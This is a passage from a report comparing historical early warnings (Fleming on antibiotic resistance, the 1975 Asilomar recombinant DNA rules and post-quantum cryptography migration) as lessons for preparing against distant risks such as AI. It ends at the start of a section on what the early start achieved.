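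Fleming's prediction depended on four smaller ones: that penicillin would become plentiful, that people would be able to take it without a doctor, that they would misuse it, and that misuse would breed resistance. Earlier in this report, a plan that depended on four independent guesses, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, had a 24 percent chance of success. Fleming's guesses were much more likely to be right. He had toured the American penicillin factories that summer, and several studies published in 1945 described ways to give the drug by mouth. By the same calculation, if each guess had a 95 percent chance of being right, there was an 81 percent chance that all four were. Still, one physician got this wrong in 1944, writing that resistance was less of a danger with penicillin than with older drugs because penicillin was too hard for patients to administer to themselves.

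Fleming's warning also had broader support among experts than concerns about AI do now. The experts whom the British government consulted on penicillin in 1947 all agreed with him, whereas 18 percent of machine-learning experts in a 2022 survey said that aligning AI with human goals was not a real problem or not an important one. But agreement with Fleming didn't lead to much research. The bacteriologist Mary Barber tracked resistant strains and tested the effect of restricting antibiotics within a hospital, but hardly anyone noticed. Nobody seems to have measured resistance outside hospitals until 1957. Interest fell further in the 1950s because companies were finding new antibiotics so quickly that most people expected them to stay ahead of resistance.

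So this case is mainly useful as a test of whether governments and the public will act on a warning when it is correct, experts accept it and new evidence arrives every few years. It provides little evidence about very early action without feedback.

### Rules for patients and an exception for farms

Britain's Parliament passed the Penicillin Act in 1947, after consulting Fleming and three other scientists. Stewart reports that Aneurin Bevan, the health minister, told Parliament that all four saw very grave dangers in unrestricted sale, because small quantities over a long time could make bacteria resistant. One member objected that controlling a medicine that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug was a novel step. The act came four years before oral penicillin went on sale, so controls were in place before the kind of misuse Fleming most feared became easy.

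US law didn't distinguish prescription medicines from others until 1951, and by 1953 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had classified antibiotics as prescription medicines. In the meantime, manufacturers in various countries had added penicillin to snuff, lozenges, toothpaste and lipstick.

Farming then created a demand for antibiotics that Fleming had not mentioned. In 1949 researchers discovered by accident that antibiotics make livestock grow faster, and in 1951 American regulators licensed them for animal feed. The British Parliament changed the law to allow the same in 1953, although members knew of the risk and one asked "whether we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". In 1969 a government-commissioned review, the Swann report, recommended a partial ban. The European Union later banned antibiotics as growth promoters and, according to Oxford Martin School's *Isolationism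 won't help us curb antibiotic resistance*, also chose to ban their preventive use in groups of farm animals from 2022.

In 1954, the British physician Lindsey Batten predicted an antibiotic crisis, and STAT (2016) says that he and other doctors who gave similar warnings were right but ignored. Pharmacies in many countries still sell antibiotics without a prescription, sometimes illegally. Even where a prescription is required, doctors prescribe antibiotics too freely. The CDC estimates that close to half of antibiotic use outside American hospitals is unnecessary or otherwise inappropriate.

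### The toll today

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) provides the newest global estimates. It estimates that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if drugs had worked against every resistant infection, and 4.71 million fewer if those infections had not happened at all. The first figure better measures the harm from resistance itself, because many of the patients counted in the second would have died even if drugs had worked against their infections.

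Both figures rely on statistical models, including for countries with no data, and they may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries. Resistance caused a much larger share of hospital deaths from severe infections than earlier models had implied.

Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million deaths a year from resistance by 2050. That is about a fifth of the 10 million a year that a well-known review for the British government warned of in 2014, a figure scientists criticised. The new forecast still adds up to more than 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050.

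Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by more than 80 percent among people aged 70 and over. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026) attributes the decline among children to vaccination and infection prevention, which people would want even without resistance. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care of severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths by 2050. That is more than the 39 million because better care would also prevent deaths from ordinary infections. New drugs against one hard-to-treat group of bacteria would prevent about 11 million deaths. So far, general capacity in health care seems to have done more against resistance than measures aimed only at it.

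### Why a correct warning changed so little

Someone who avoids antibiotics bears all the harm of doing without them but shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a course of antibiotics shortens a patient's illness by half a day, and that the resistance it spreads causes five days of illness in total across a city of a million people. The city loses ten times as much as the patient gains, but the patient's own share of that loss is less than half a second. Even a patient who understands resistance perfectly will still want the pills, so a public warning can't do much by itself.

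Farmers have the same problem, and competition makes it worse. A farmer who stops putting antibiotics in feed raises smaller animals than the neighbours do and is still exposed to resistant bacteria from their farms. Kirchhelle (2018), a historian of antibiotics in farming, counts such economic dependencies among the main reasons that the world uses so many antibiotics. Countries can also leave it to one another to limit antibiotic use, since resistant bacteria cross borders.

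Selfishness is only part of the explanation. A doctor who can't test for the cause of an infection has to guess, and often prescribes an antibiotic to be safe. Only 36 percent of countries have a national laboratory that can test for resistance in all the germs the World Health Organization (WHO) monitors, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). It was reasonable in the 1950s to count on new drugs, which did keep coming for years, but it was a mistake to prepare so little for when they stopped. Governments are still better at writing plans than at funding them. Of 183 countries that WHO surveyed in 2026, nearly nine in ten had a national plan against resistance, but only 42 said theirs was funded, in operation and monitored for results.

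One reply is that the response would have been even weaker without the early warnings. This is convincing for Britain, which controlled penicillin during the war only because it was scarce. Once factories made enough of it, the danger of resistance was the main reason left to restrict its sale, since the drug isn't poisonous. Without that argument, Parliament might well have delayed restrictions by ten years or more, until resistant infections were common outside hospitals. The American rules are weaker evidence. An FDA official who defended them in 1953 listed resistance as one of several dangers, along with wrong doses and allergic reactions, and the other dangers might have been enough to justify the rules.

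Fleming's own contribution to this is harder to judge. Stewart concludes that Fleming probably reduced misuse and played a part in the 1947 act, but that his success was limited. There are no surveys to show whether the lecture changed what patients did, and Stewart infers its effect mostly from Fleming's fame. The Oxford Martin School says that Allied doctors were already warning of resistance in hospitals and air-raid shelters five years before the lecture, presumably to the older sulfa drugs. The three other scientists whom Bevan consulted would probably have given the same advice without Fleming. His name may have helped the bill through Parliament, where speakers in both houses invoked it, but Britain would probably have restricted penicillin within a few years anyway.

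## Recombinant DNA: the moratorium and the Asilomar conference, 1973–1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. When they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign genes each time it divides, and may also make the proteins they code for. In the 1970s the biologists who had developed the technique stopped some of their own experiments, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers, and drew up safety rules that became the basis of US government policy. Only a small group of researchers, funded mostly by one government agency, had to change what they did, whereas acting on Fleming's warning would have required millions of patients, doctors and farmers to change their habits.

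### From one experiment to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. An escaped strain might conceivably have spread cancer genes from person to person. Grace describes how Berg's student Janet Mertz explained the plan on a course taught by the biologist Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg and told him not to do it. Berg argued back, but most of the colleagues he asked disliked the idea too. David Baltimore thought the danger was probably small but couldn't say it was zero. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Berg also discussed the hazards with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. He and his colleagues made the combined DNA in 1972, but he decided not to put it into bacteria.

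Pollack later said he was free to worry because his own work didn't need the technique. If it had, he thought, he would probably have found a reason not to worry.

Berg's method was so laborious that few laboratories could have copied it. Within about a year there was a much easier one, which Herbert Boyer described in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. It let almost any competent laboratory join DNA from any two organisms. The scientists at the conference voted overwhelmingly to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and by a smaller majority to make the letter public. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the conference, wrote the letter, and *Science* published it that September.

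The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which published a letter on 26 July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as putting genes for bacterial toxins or antibiotic resistance into plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* adds that the committee only urged caution about a third kind, joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. The committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

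Nobody could enforce this moratorium, and Baltimore had wondered beforehand whether such a small group could bring one about. Grace found that everyone apparently kept to it, including scientists who thought it unnecessary, though her main source is Berg, who had called for the moratorium and had some reason to remember it as a success. It probably helped that the letter's signatories included many of the leading molecular biologists, and that they asked for a pause only until a conference could meet.

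### The meeting of February 1975

About 140 researchers came to Asilomar, more than fifty of them from outside the United States, along with lawyers, journalists and a few people from industry. Berg put plenty of ordinary science on the programme because he thought scientists would get bored discussing only risks. Hardly anyone had data on the risks, and few attendees knew much about infectious disease. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, recounts that James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, heckled that they couldn't even measure the risks. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but had since turned against any restrictions.

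On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if the research hurt somebody. Berg recalled that some of the audience "blanched", and he thought this session changed the outcome. People who had seen no need for rules now agreed that they had to settle on some before they left.

The organisers presented a draft statement the next day. They had planned not to hold a vote because they expected to lose it, but participants insisted on one, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the draft. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the easier method, voted against it. He said later that people had been afraid to speak their minds, so the consensus may have been weaker than the show of hands suggested. The organisers edited the statement after the vote, and the biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that it no longer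 matched what he had voted for.

### How the guidelines worked

*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out the two principles the meeting adopted. Scientists should consider containment when they design an experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The meeting's statement therefore sorted experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, each with its own precautions. It put a few experiments into a separate class that nobody should do yet, because no available precaution was good enough.

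Physical containment meant using equipment and procedures to keep microbes inside the laboratory. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live anywhere else. For example, a scientist could remove a gene that a strain of *E. coli* needs to make an essential nutrient, and then supply that nutrient in the laboratory. Bacteria that escaped into a sewer were supposed to starve without it.

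Combining physical and biological barriers can make containment much more effective. Suppose, with invented figures, that one bacterium in a million gets past the physical barriers and that one escaped bacterium in a million survives outside. If the two barriers fail independently, one in a trillion will both escape and survive. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about one per litre would escape and survive, compared with about a million per litre if the laboratory relied on physical barriers alone.

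The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the statement into detailed guidelines. Its advisory committee produced a draft in July 1975, and 48 biologists petitioned against it because they thought it lowered the standards "substantially". The committee reviewed its drafts and wrote a new version, and the NIH issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976.

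The guidelines never became law. The NIH made them a condition of its grants, and at first required each institution to sign an agreement to follow them. A university that broke the rules could lose its funding. Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore them, but Berg told Grace that industry followed them more faithfully than almost any university. He thought companies feared that their neighbours would picket a factory known to be careless about safety, and they could easily afford secure buildings.

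The scientists made the rules strict at first and expected to relax them as evidence came in. The NIH has since revised the guidelines nearly 30 times, and by 2015 they put few limits on ordinary experiments. Collingridge later recommended choosing rules that are easy to correct, as these were. If Congress had passed a law in 1976 instead, it would probably have been much harder to loosen.

### The danger that didn't come

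Scientists have done hundreds of millions of experiments with recombinant DNA, and Berg wrote in 2004 that nobody had documented any harm to public health from them. Grace concludes that the dangers discussed at Asilomar were almost non-existent. Nobody at the meeting knew that bacteria in nature take up foreign DNA all the time. Also, almost any change to a wild organism makes it less able to survive.

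The prediction was less bad than this makes it sound, because most of the organisers never thought disaster was likely. Berg said the members of his committee believed the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but none of them could say the risk was zero. Even a 1 percent chance of disaster can justify a few months' delay, though the disaster usually won't happen. Scientists disagree about whether the organisers should have known better in 1975. Grace could not settle this, and MIRI warned that nobody had independently vetted her conclusions.

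The clearest benefit was safer handling of ordinary microbes, which hardly anyone had been aiming for. Many of the people who took up the new technique were biochemists with no training in handling microbes. They sucked up liquids by mouth through glass tubes and poured gallons of live culture down the sink, which horrified colleagues used to working with dangerous germs. The guidelines forced them to learn safer methods, which also protect people from natural germs, the greater danger. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since the NIH already had a committee on biological hazards and its reviewers were flagging risky grant applications. Grace's evidence that the meeting sped it up comes mainly from what Berg and the geneticist George Church told her, but their accounts agree, and Church wasn't at Asilomar, so he had no part in it to defend.

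The rules also delayed research. Watson said they held up his laboratory's work for about two years. With hindsight that time was wasted, and the delay may have set back some useful medicine a little.

### Dangers fifteen years ahead

Asilomar shared several features that Berger thought made early work unpromising. The danger was fairly new, people had to speculate about it, most of the precautions would be useless if the danger wasn't real, and nobody could safely learn by letting a dangerous organism escape. But many leading scientists were worried, and Grace found that nobody at the meeting was preparing for a danger fifteen years away.

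The scientists discussed experiments they could already do. Even the experiments they ruled out were feasible in 1975. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years off, because they were busy with what was already possible. The working groups mentioned some later dangers, such as factories growing huge quantities of engineered bacteria to make insulin, but insulin from such bacteria was in clinical trials by 1980. Singer wrote in 1978 that predicting when scientists will achieve something is "a foolish exercise doomed to failure".

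The lead time was therefore close to zero, so Asilomar is very weak evidence about planning a decade ahead and better evidence that scientists can respond quickly to a surprise. Baltimore didn't know of anyone who had predicted the technique, so nobody could have prepared for it specifically. Some general capacity to respond did exist by then. Berg had helped organise an earlier meeting at Asilomar about the risks of tumour viruses. In 1970 Singer had invited him to dinner with the bioethicist Leon Kass, who afterwards recommended drawing attention to ethical problems by writing to a journal. Singer wrote such a letter in 1973, though Grace couldn't tell whether Kass's advice had influenced her.

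The organisers also excluded two longer-term subjects, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, as Baltimore announced at the opening session. He and Berg later said that scientists had no special authority on the ethical questions and no control over weapons. One working group still asked for a treaty against engineering microbes for military use, and after the meeting Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency about the danger.

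There was a good practical reason for the exclusion. Berg and Baltimore both think they reached agreement because they kept to scientific questions, and they say that later attempts to copy Asilomar for stem cells failed because people disagreed about religion and values. But the exclusion also meant that the meeting ignored the one danger that was already becoming real. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were part of it. Soviet scientists later used recombinant DNA in their weapons work. Rules about laboratory accidents would not have stopped them, and discussing weapons at Asilomar probably would not have either.

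### If the danger had been real

The danger turned out to be so small that the rules were never really tested, so Grace imagined two other histories. In the first, the scientists know only what they knew in 1975 and take the same precautions, but recombinant organisms turn out to be about as dangerous as anyone plausibly feared.

Those precautions would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Church and his colleagues later tested the weakened bacteria and found that they survived better than their makers had believed. The weakened bacteria can get the nutrient they cannot make from wild *E. coli* that break open in guts and sewers. If one escaped bacterium in a thousand survives rather than one in a million, the laboratory in the earlier example releases about a thousand survivors per litre instead of one.

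How much this matters depends on how bad one escape would be. Grace supposes that organisms escape about once a month and that the rules halve the chance. If each escape gives people a stomach ache, the rules halve the harm, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. For a danger that severe, people need almost perfect precautions or they have to forgo the experiment. The scientists accepted this for the few experiments they deferred, but deferring all the dangerous ones would have required recognising them in advance.

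In Grace's second history, the experiments look much worse when the scientists examine them. The scientists could have moved many of them to a stricter level of precautions or into the prohibited class. But they already had trouble designing precautions for the experiments at the top of the scale, so they would have had to stop anything much worse.

Berg and Mertz had both given up an experiment because of a risk they thought tiny, at some personal sacrifice, and the whole field had kept to the moratorium. But postponing a few kinds of experiment for several months is much easier than abandoning the most exciting technique in biology. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. A minority thought it wrong in principle to restrict science. Watson wrote in 1979 that he wouldn't spend a penny on finding out whether recombinant DNA could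 cause new diseases.

Money was also becoming involved. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified to learn a few weeks before the meeting that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly applied for a patent on one of the main techniques.

With strong evidence of danger, the scientists would quite likely have stopped, or the NIH would have stopped funding them. Grace doesn't think it's obvious that they would have stopped if they had thought there was a moderate risk but lacked strong evidence. That seems right, and this case matters most for a new technology, because strong evidence often comes only from an accident. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that even the original agreement would be harder to reach today, because the field is much larger and more competitive.

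### Who should have decided

Critics have said since the 1970s that the scientists wrote their own rules mainly to keep the government from writing them. There is plenty of evidence for this motive. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, repeatedly warned the participants that the government would step in if they did nothing. In 1976 Singer wrote that she and her colleagues were "trying to stop any interest in legislation". Boyer found the whole effort self-serving.

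Most of the people who made the decisions also stood to gain from the research. The historian Sheldon Krimsky points out that few participants came from the health sciences and none represented environmental interests. When one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers declined to publish its view at length beside their own. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that such self-government secured scientists' freedom in the short run but eventually made people distrust them.

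In their defence, the organisers say they voluntarily drew attention to the risks of their own work, in front of about 15 journalists. Berg believes this won them a lot of public trust that they wouldn't have had if others had raised the issue. They also knew the techniques better than any legislator, and they wrote rules that could change quickly.

The defence is convincing about the rules themselves, which were stricter than they needed to be. That suggests the scientists wanted more than to protect their experiments. The criticism is stronger in Grace's second history, where the research might have had to end altogether, because the people at Asilomar would have been the least willing to end it. A wider group might have been more willing. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT for three months, later extended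 to six, even though Singer had assured it that the NIH guidelines were good enough. The council then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

Congress also considered bills to control the research but never passed one. Grace thinks the guidelines plausibly averted regulation. Berg thinks politicians lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technique could make money. If he is right, Congress might have left the field alone even without Asilomar, but perhaps only after several years with no rules.

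### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers tried to correct some of the faults of the 1975 conference by inviting social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, and by making biological weapons one of the five themes. Critics still objected that scientists were governing themselves. Center for Genetics and Society (2025) reported that 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed a statement questioning the meeting's democratic legitimacy.

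Participants reached no single conclusion at the meeting. They spent the next three months writing and revising short documents, which they called entreaties, and published the 27 that at least 10 percent of participants endorsed. One condemned biological weapons, and others dealt with synthetic cells and with the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Two on the use of genetic engineering in conservation only set out the arguments on each side.

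Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that this was a step backwards in one respect. In 1975 the scientists promised to restrict their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into a rule. An entreaty asks somebody else to act, so it gives a regulator much less to build on. This is fair, but the task had also become harder. The scientists of 1975 had one question to answer and could carry out most of their recommendations themselves. No group of 300 people could promise anything on behalf of everyone who now builds organisms or trains AI models on genetic data.

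Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that participants discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of many species. Its developers left out the viruses known to infect people, but within a month of its publication a user had put the virus data back in and posted the result online. The old rules relied on researchers being able to keep dangerous organisms in a laboratory and on funders being able to punish those who didn't. Neither works well for a file that anyone can copy. Containment is also no use for organisms meant for release, such as bacteria that fertilise crops.

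The 2025 meeting had gaps too. Cobb, who took part, says that nobody debated the genetic engineering of humans, and that there was little discussion of experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although the organisers had wanted it. He thinks people should decide whether to develop a technology before anyone is making money from it, as biologists have recently tried to do with mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The scientists only just managed this in 1975, and it helped that the patent application was still secret. Cobb thinks that if the other participants had known about the application, they would have seen the attempt at self-regulation as a way to get rich quickly.

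## Quantum computers and encryption: replacing codes before they can be broken

Cryptographers have had to prepare for a machine that doesn't exist yet, whereas the biologists at Asilomar made rules for experiments they could already do. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations very fast, could break the codes that protect most internet traffic. As of December 2026 nobody has announced a machine large enough to do this, so cryptographers have had at least 32 years' warning.

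### How the attack would work

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a line that other people may be watching. They do this with public-key cryptography, in which a computer publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. They then use the secret key to encrypt their messages with a different kind of code, called symmetric encryption. Public-key cryptography also produces digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update came from its maker.

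In RSA, one of the most widely used public-key systems, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Any computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody has found a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from a 617-digit product, the length used in the common 2048-bit version.

Shor turned this problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and write down the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. Halfway through the first cycle, the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With a larger number, the two neighbours usually each share a factor with it, which an ordinary computer can extract quickly. If they don't, one starts again with powers of a different number.

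For a 617-digit number, the pattern is normally far too long for an ordinary computer to find where it repeats. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. Shor worked out how to calculate the remainders for a huge range of powers together, then make the results interfere so that a measurement reveals the pattern's length. A version of this method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key system with shorter keys.

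Symmetric encryption is much safer from quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) believes its approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security will still be strong enough, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

Spies can use a future quantum computer to read encrypted messages that people send today. They record a conversation, including the opening exchange in which the two computers agree on a key, and store it until they have a quantum computer that can work out the key. ExecutiveGov's *GAO: Federal Agencies Not Ready for Quantum Threat* reports that, according to the US National Security Agency, attackers are already collecting data for this purpose. Switching to better encryption later can't protect conversations they have already recorded. Digital signatures are less urgent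 to replace, because nobody can forge one with a quantum computer until the machine exists.

### Mosca's rule

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this into a simple test. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to migrate to new codes, and z the number of years until the machine exists. If

x + y > z,

it is already too late to protect everything.

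Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 15 years, the hospital needs 10 years to change its codes, and a quantum computer that can break the old codes will exist in 20 years. The first two periods add up to 25 years, five more than the hospital has. A record sent with the old codes just before the change is complete must stay secret until year 25, but a spy who kept a copy can read it in year 20. Everything the hospital sends between year 5 and year 10 is similarly exposed. To avoid that, the hospital would have to finish the change in five years, or have started it five years ago.

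Applying the rule often doesn't require knowing when the machine will arrive. *Quantum Computing* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, says that some experts predict a code-breaking machine within 10 to 20 years. The hospital is late whether the machine takes 10 years or 20. The arrival date does matter for a shop whose payment data loses its value after a year. Since 1 + 10 = 11, the shop is late only if the machine comes within 11 years.

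Planners can do little about how long a medical record stays sensitive or when somebody builds a quantum computer, so they mostly control how long migration to new codes takes. NIST says that earlier migrations took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. Designing and testing the new codes takes years more, and people can do all of this work without knowing when a quantum computer will be built.

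### From a conference to a standard

In 2006 cryptographers met in Leuven, Belgium, for PQCrypto, the first conference on post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum codes run on ordinary computers, but neither ordinary nor quantum computers should be able to break them. The conference's influence is hard to trace. AI Impacts spent 45 minutes on it for the 2020 survey and found too little information to rate it, though it gave Open Quantum Safe, a later software project in the same field, 6.80 out of 10.

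NIST opened a public competition in 2016. Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026) reports that groups from 25 countries proposed 82 algorithms. This would have been difficult if nobody had already been working on the subject. NIST published the designs, and cryptographers, including the rival teams, tried to break them.

In 2022 researchers broke two prominent candidates. Rainbow, a signature method, was a finalist when Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed how to compute a secret key from the public one in about 53 hours on a laptop. That summer NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, for further study. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru in Leuven recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Both attacks were on versions meant for the competition's lowest security level, but the ideas behind them were serious enough to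 end both candidates' chances.

Neither attack needed a quantum computer. If governments had rushed to adopt Rainbow or SIKE on its own in 2018, they would have replaced a code that only a future quantum computer could break with one that a laptop or a single processor could break. The years of testing refined the designs and also gave cryptographers the kind of feedback that Berger thought early planners usually lack. The failures caused the designers some embarrassment but did the public no harm.

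Surviving a few years of public attack doesn't prove that a code is safe, though. Both candidates had survived about five years before they fell. Cryptographers can reason about what a quantum computer would do to the remaining designs, but they can't run a full-sized attack. RSA was 16 years old when Shor found his method, and somebody may yet find an equally surprising attack on the replacements.

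In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The main one, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a key, and its security depends on a problem involving simultaneous equations. Computers can easily solve ordinary simultaneous equations, even with hundreds of unknowns, but adding a small random error to each answer makes every known method of finding the unknowns impractically slow, even on a quantum computer.

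ML-DSA, which is for signatures, uses mathematics related to ML-KEM's. The remaining standard, SLH-DSA, is also for signatures but uses different mathematics in case the first kind fails. NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM in March 2025 for the same reason. NIST was still evaluating nine more signature methods in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*.

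Organisations can also guard against a bad choice by combining an old code with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), instructions from the White House budget office to federal agencies, accepts this as a stopgap but warns that it is complicated and adds risks.

### How large the machine would have to be

Qubits are prone to errors, and most of the estimates below assume about one error in every thousand operations. To find and correct these errors, the machine has to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones, so the number of physical qubits is a rough measure of how hard the machine would be to build.

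Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, has produced two of the best-known estimates. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the task would require 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits running for less than a week. Both papers make the same assumptions about the hardware, so the whole reduction came from better methods.

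His new design keeps 1,280 logical qubits in compact storage, at 430 physical qubits each, and another 131 ready for use, at 1,352 each. The working area takes up the space of 126 more:

1,280 × 430 + (131 + 126) × 1,352 = 897,864.

He rounded this up to a million. Each run takes about 12 hours and the attack requires about nine runs, so it takes about five days with an allowance for failures.

The 2019 machine would use 160 million qubit-hours (20 million qubits for 8 hours), and the 2025 machine about 107 million. Total work therefore fell by only a third, and most of the reduction in qubits came from running the machine for longer. That reduction still matters a great deal to anyone planning a defence, because a smaller machine will probably be built sooner.

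Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without assuming different hardware, as other researchers have since done. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists a design called Pinnacle, which would need fewer than 100,000 qubits, and another that could run Shor's algorithm with as few as 10,000 qubits made from single atoms. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives a figure of 22,593 "cat" qubits, which are designed to make one of the two basic kinds of error very rare.

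Breaking an elliptic-curve code takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA, because elliptic-curve keys are shorter. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine with fewer than half a million qubits could break a common elliptic-curve code in minutes.

| Estimate | Code | Physical qubits | Time |
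|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA, 2048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA, 2048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | RSA, 2048 bits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The most reliable comparison in the table is between Gidney's two figures, which show a drop of about 95 percent in six years. The cat-qubit figure depends on hardware that behaves differently from the hardware Gidney assumed, and engineers may find 20,000 qubits of one type harder to build than a million of another, so the table doesn't show that the task became almost a thousand times easier in seven years.

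Babbush and his colleagues, who included Gidney, decided not to publish their method, arguing that quantum computing had advanced far enough that researchers should stop publishing the details of better attacks. Instead they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets other people verify that a method exists without learning how it works. Szilárd had faced a similar problem when he wanted to warn his government about the chain reaction without telling Germany.

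The secrecy didn't last long. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that an independent construction whose main step needs similar computing resources was made public in June 2026, about three months after the Google estimate.

### The deadlines and who is meeting them

The United States set 2035 as the target for moving its federal systems to the new codes in a presidential memorandum of 2022. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, brought the date forward for the most sensitive systems outside national security. NIST completed its own timetable on 27 October. As of December 2026, the main American deadlines are:

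| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| From 2027 | New commercial products for national security systems must support quantum-resistant codes |
| End of 2030 | The most sensitive other federal systems must agree on keys with the new codes |
| End of 2031 | The same systems must use the new signatures |
| 2035 | Federal agencies finish moving their remaining systems |

NIST will "deprecate" the old public-key codes after 2030 and "disallow" them after 2035. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), an organisation may keep using a deprecated code if it accepts the risk, but may not use a disallowed code for the purpose in question. NIST's timetable doesn't bind most private companies, but they often follow its standards. The executive order also directs officials to draft a rule that would bind many government contractors by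 the end of 2030.

Other governments have set their own migration dates. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) lists milestones in 24 jurisdictions. Google has chosen 2029 for its own migration, partly because it thinks a quantum computer that can break current encryption is getting closer, a Google policy analyst told congressional staff (MeriTalk, *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*).

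Gidney supports NIST's dates, though he doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030. He wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." This is a sensible way to choose a deadline when nobody can forecast the danger well. But the deadlines are ambitious. At the pace of earlier migrations, standards published in 2024 would come into full use between 2034 and 2044, so finishing by 2035 would mean moving about as fast as the fastest earlier migration.

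Some of the largest companies have made a good start. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Pushes Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Across Critical Sectors*, NIST's director said in September 2026 that Apple, Google, IBM and Amazon were adopting the standards at scale and that Chrome already uses ML-KEM.

The American government was much further behind when GAO audited 24 agencies. None had fully completed the three preparatory steps: listing the systems that use vulnerable codes, working out the cost of replacing them, and testing the new codes. MeriTalk's *GAO: Federal Agencies Haven’t Fully Prepared for PQC Transition* says that only one agency had a complete list, 18 reported a lack of expertise, and none had tested the new codes in its own systems. An official estimate put the cost for priority systems at about $7.1 billion, much of it for replacing old equipment. FedScoop's *Work needed to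 fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* gives the audit period as February 2024 to September 2025, so the audit can't show whether the June 2026 order has helped.

### What the early start achieved

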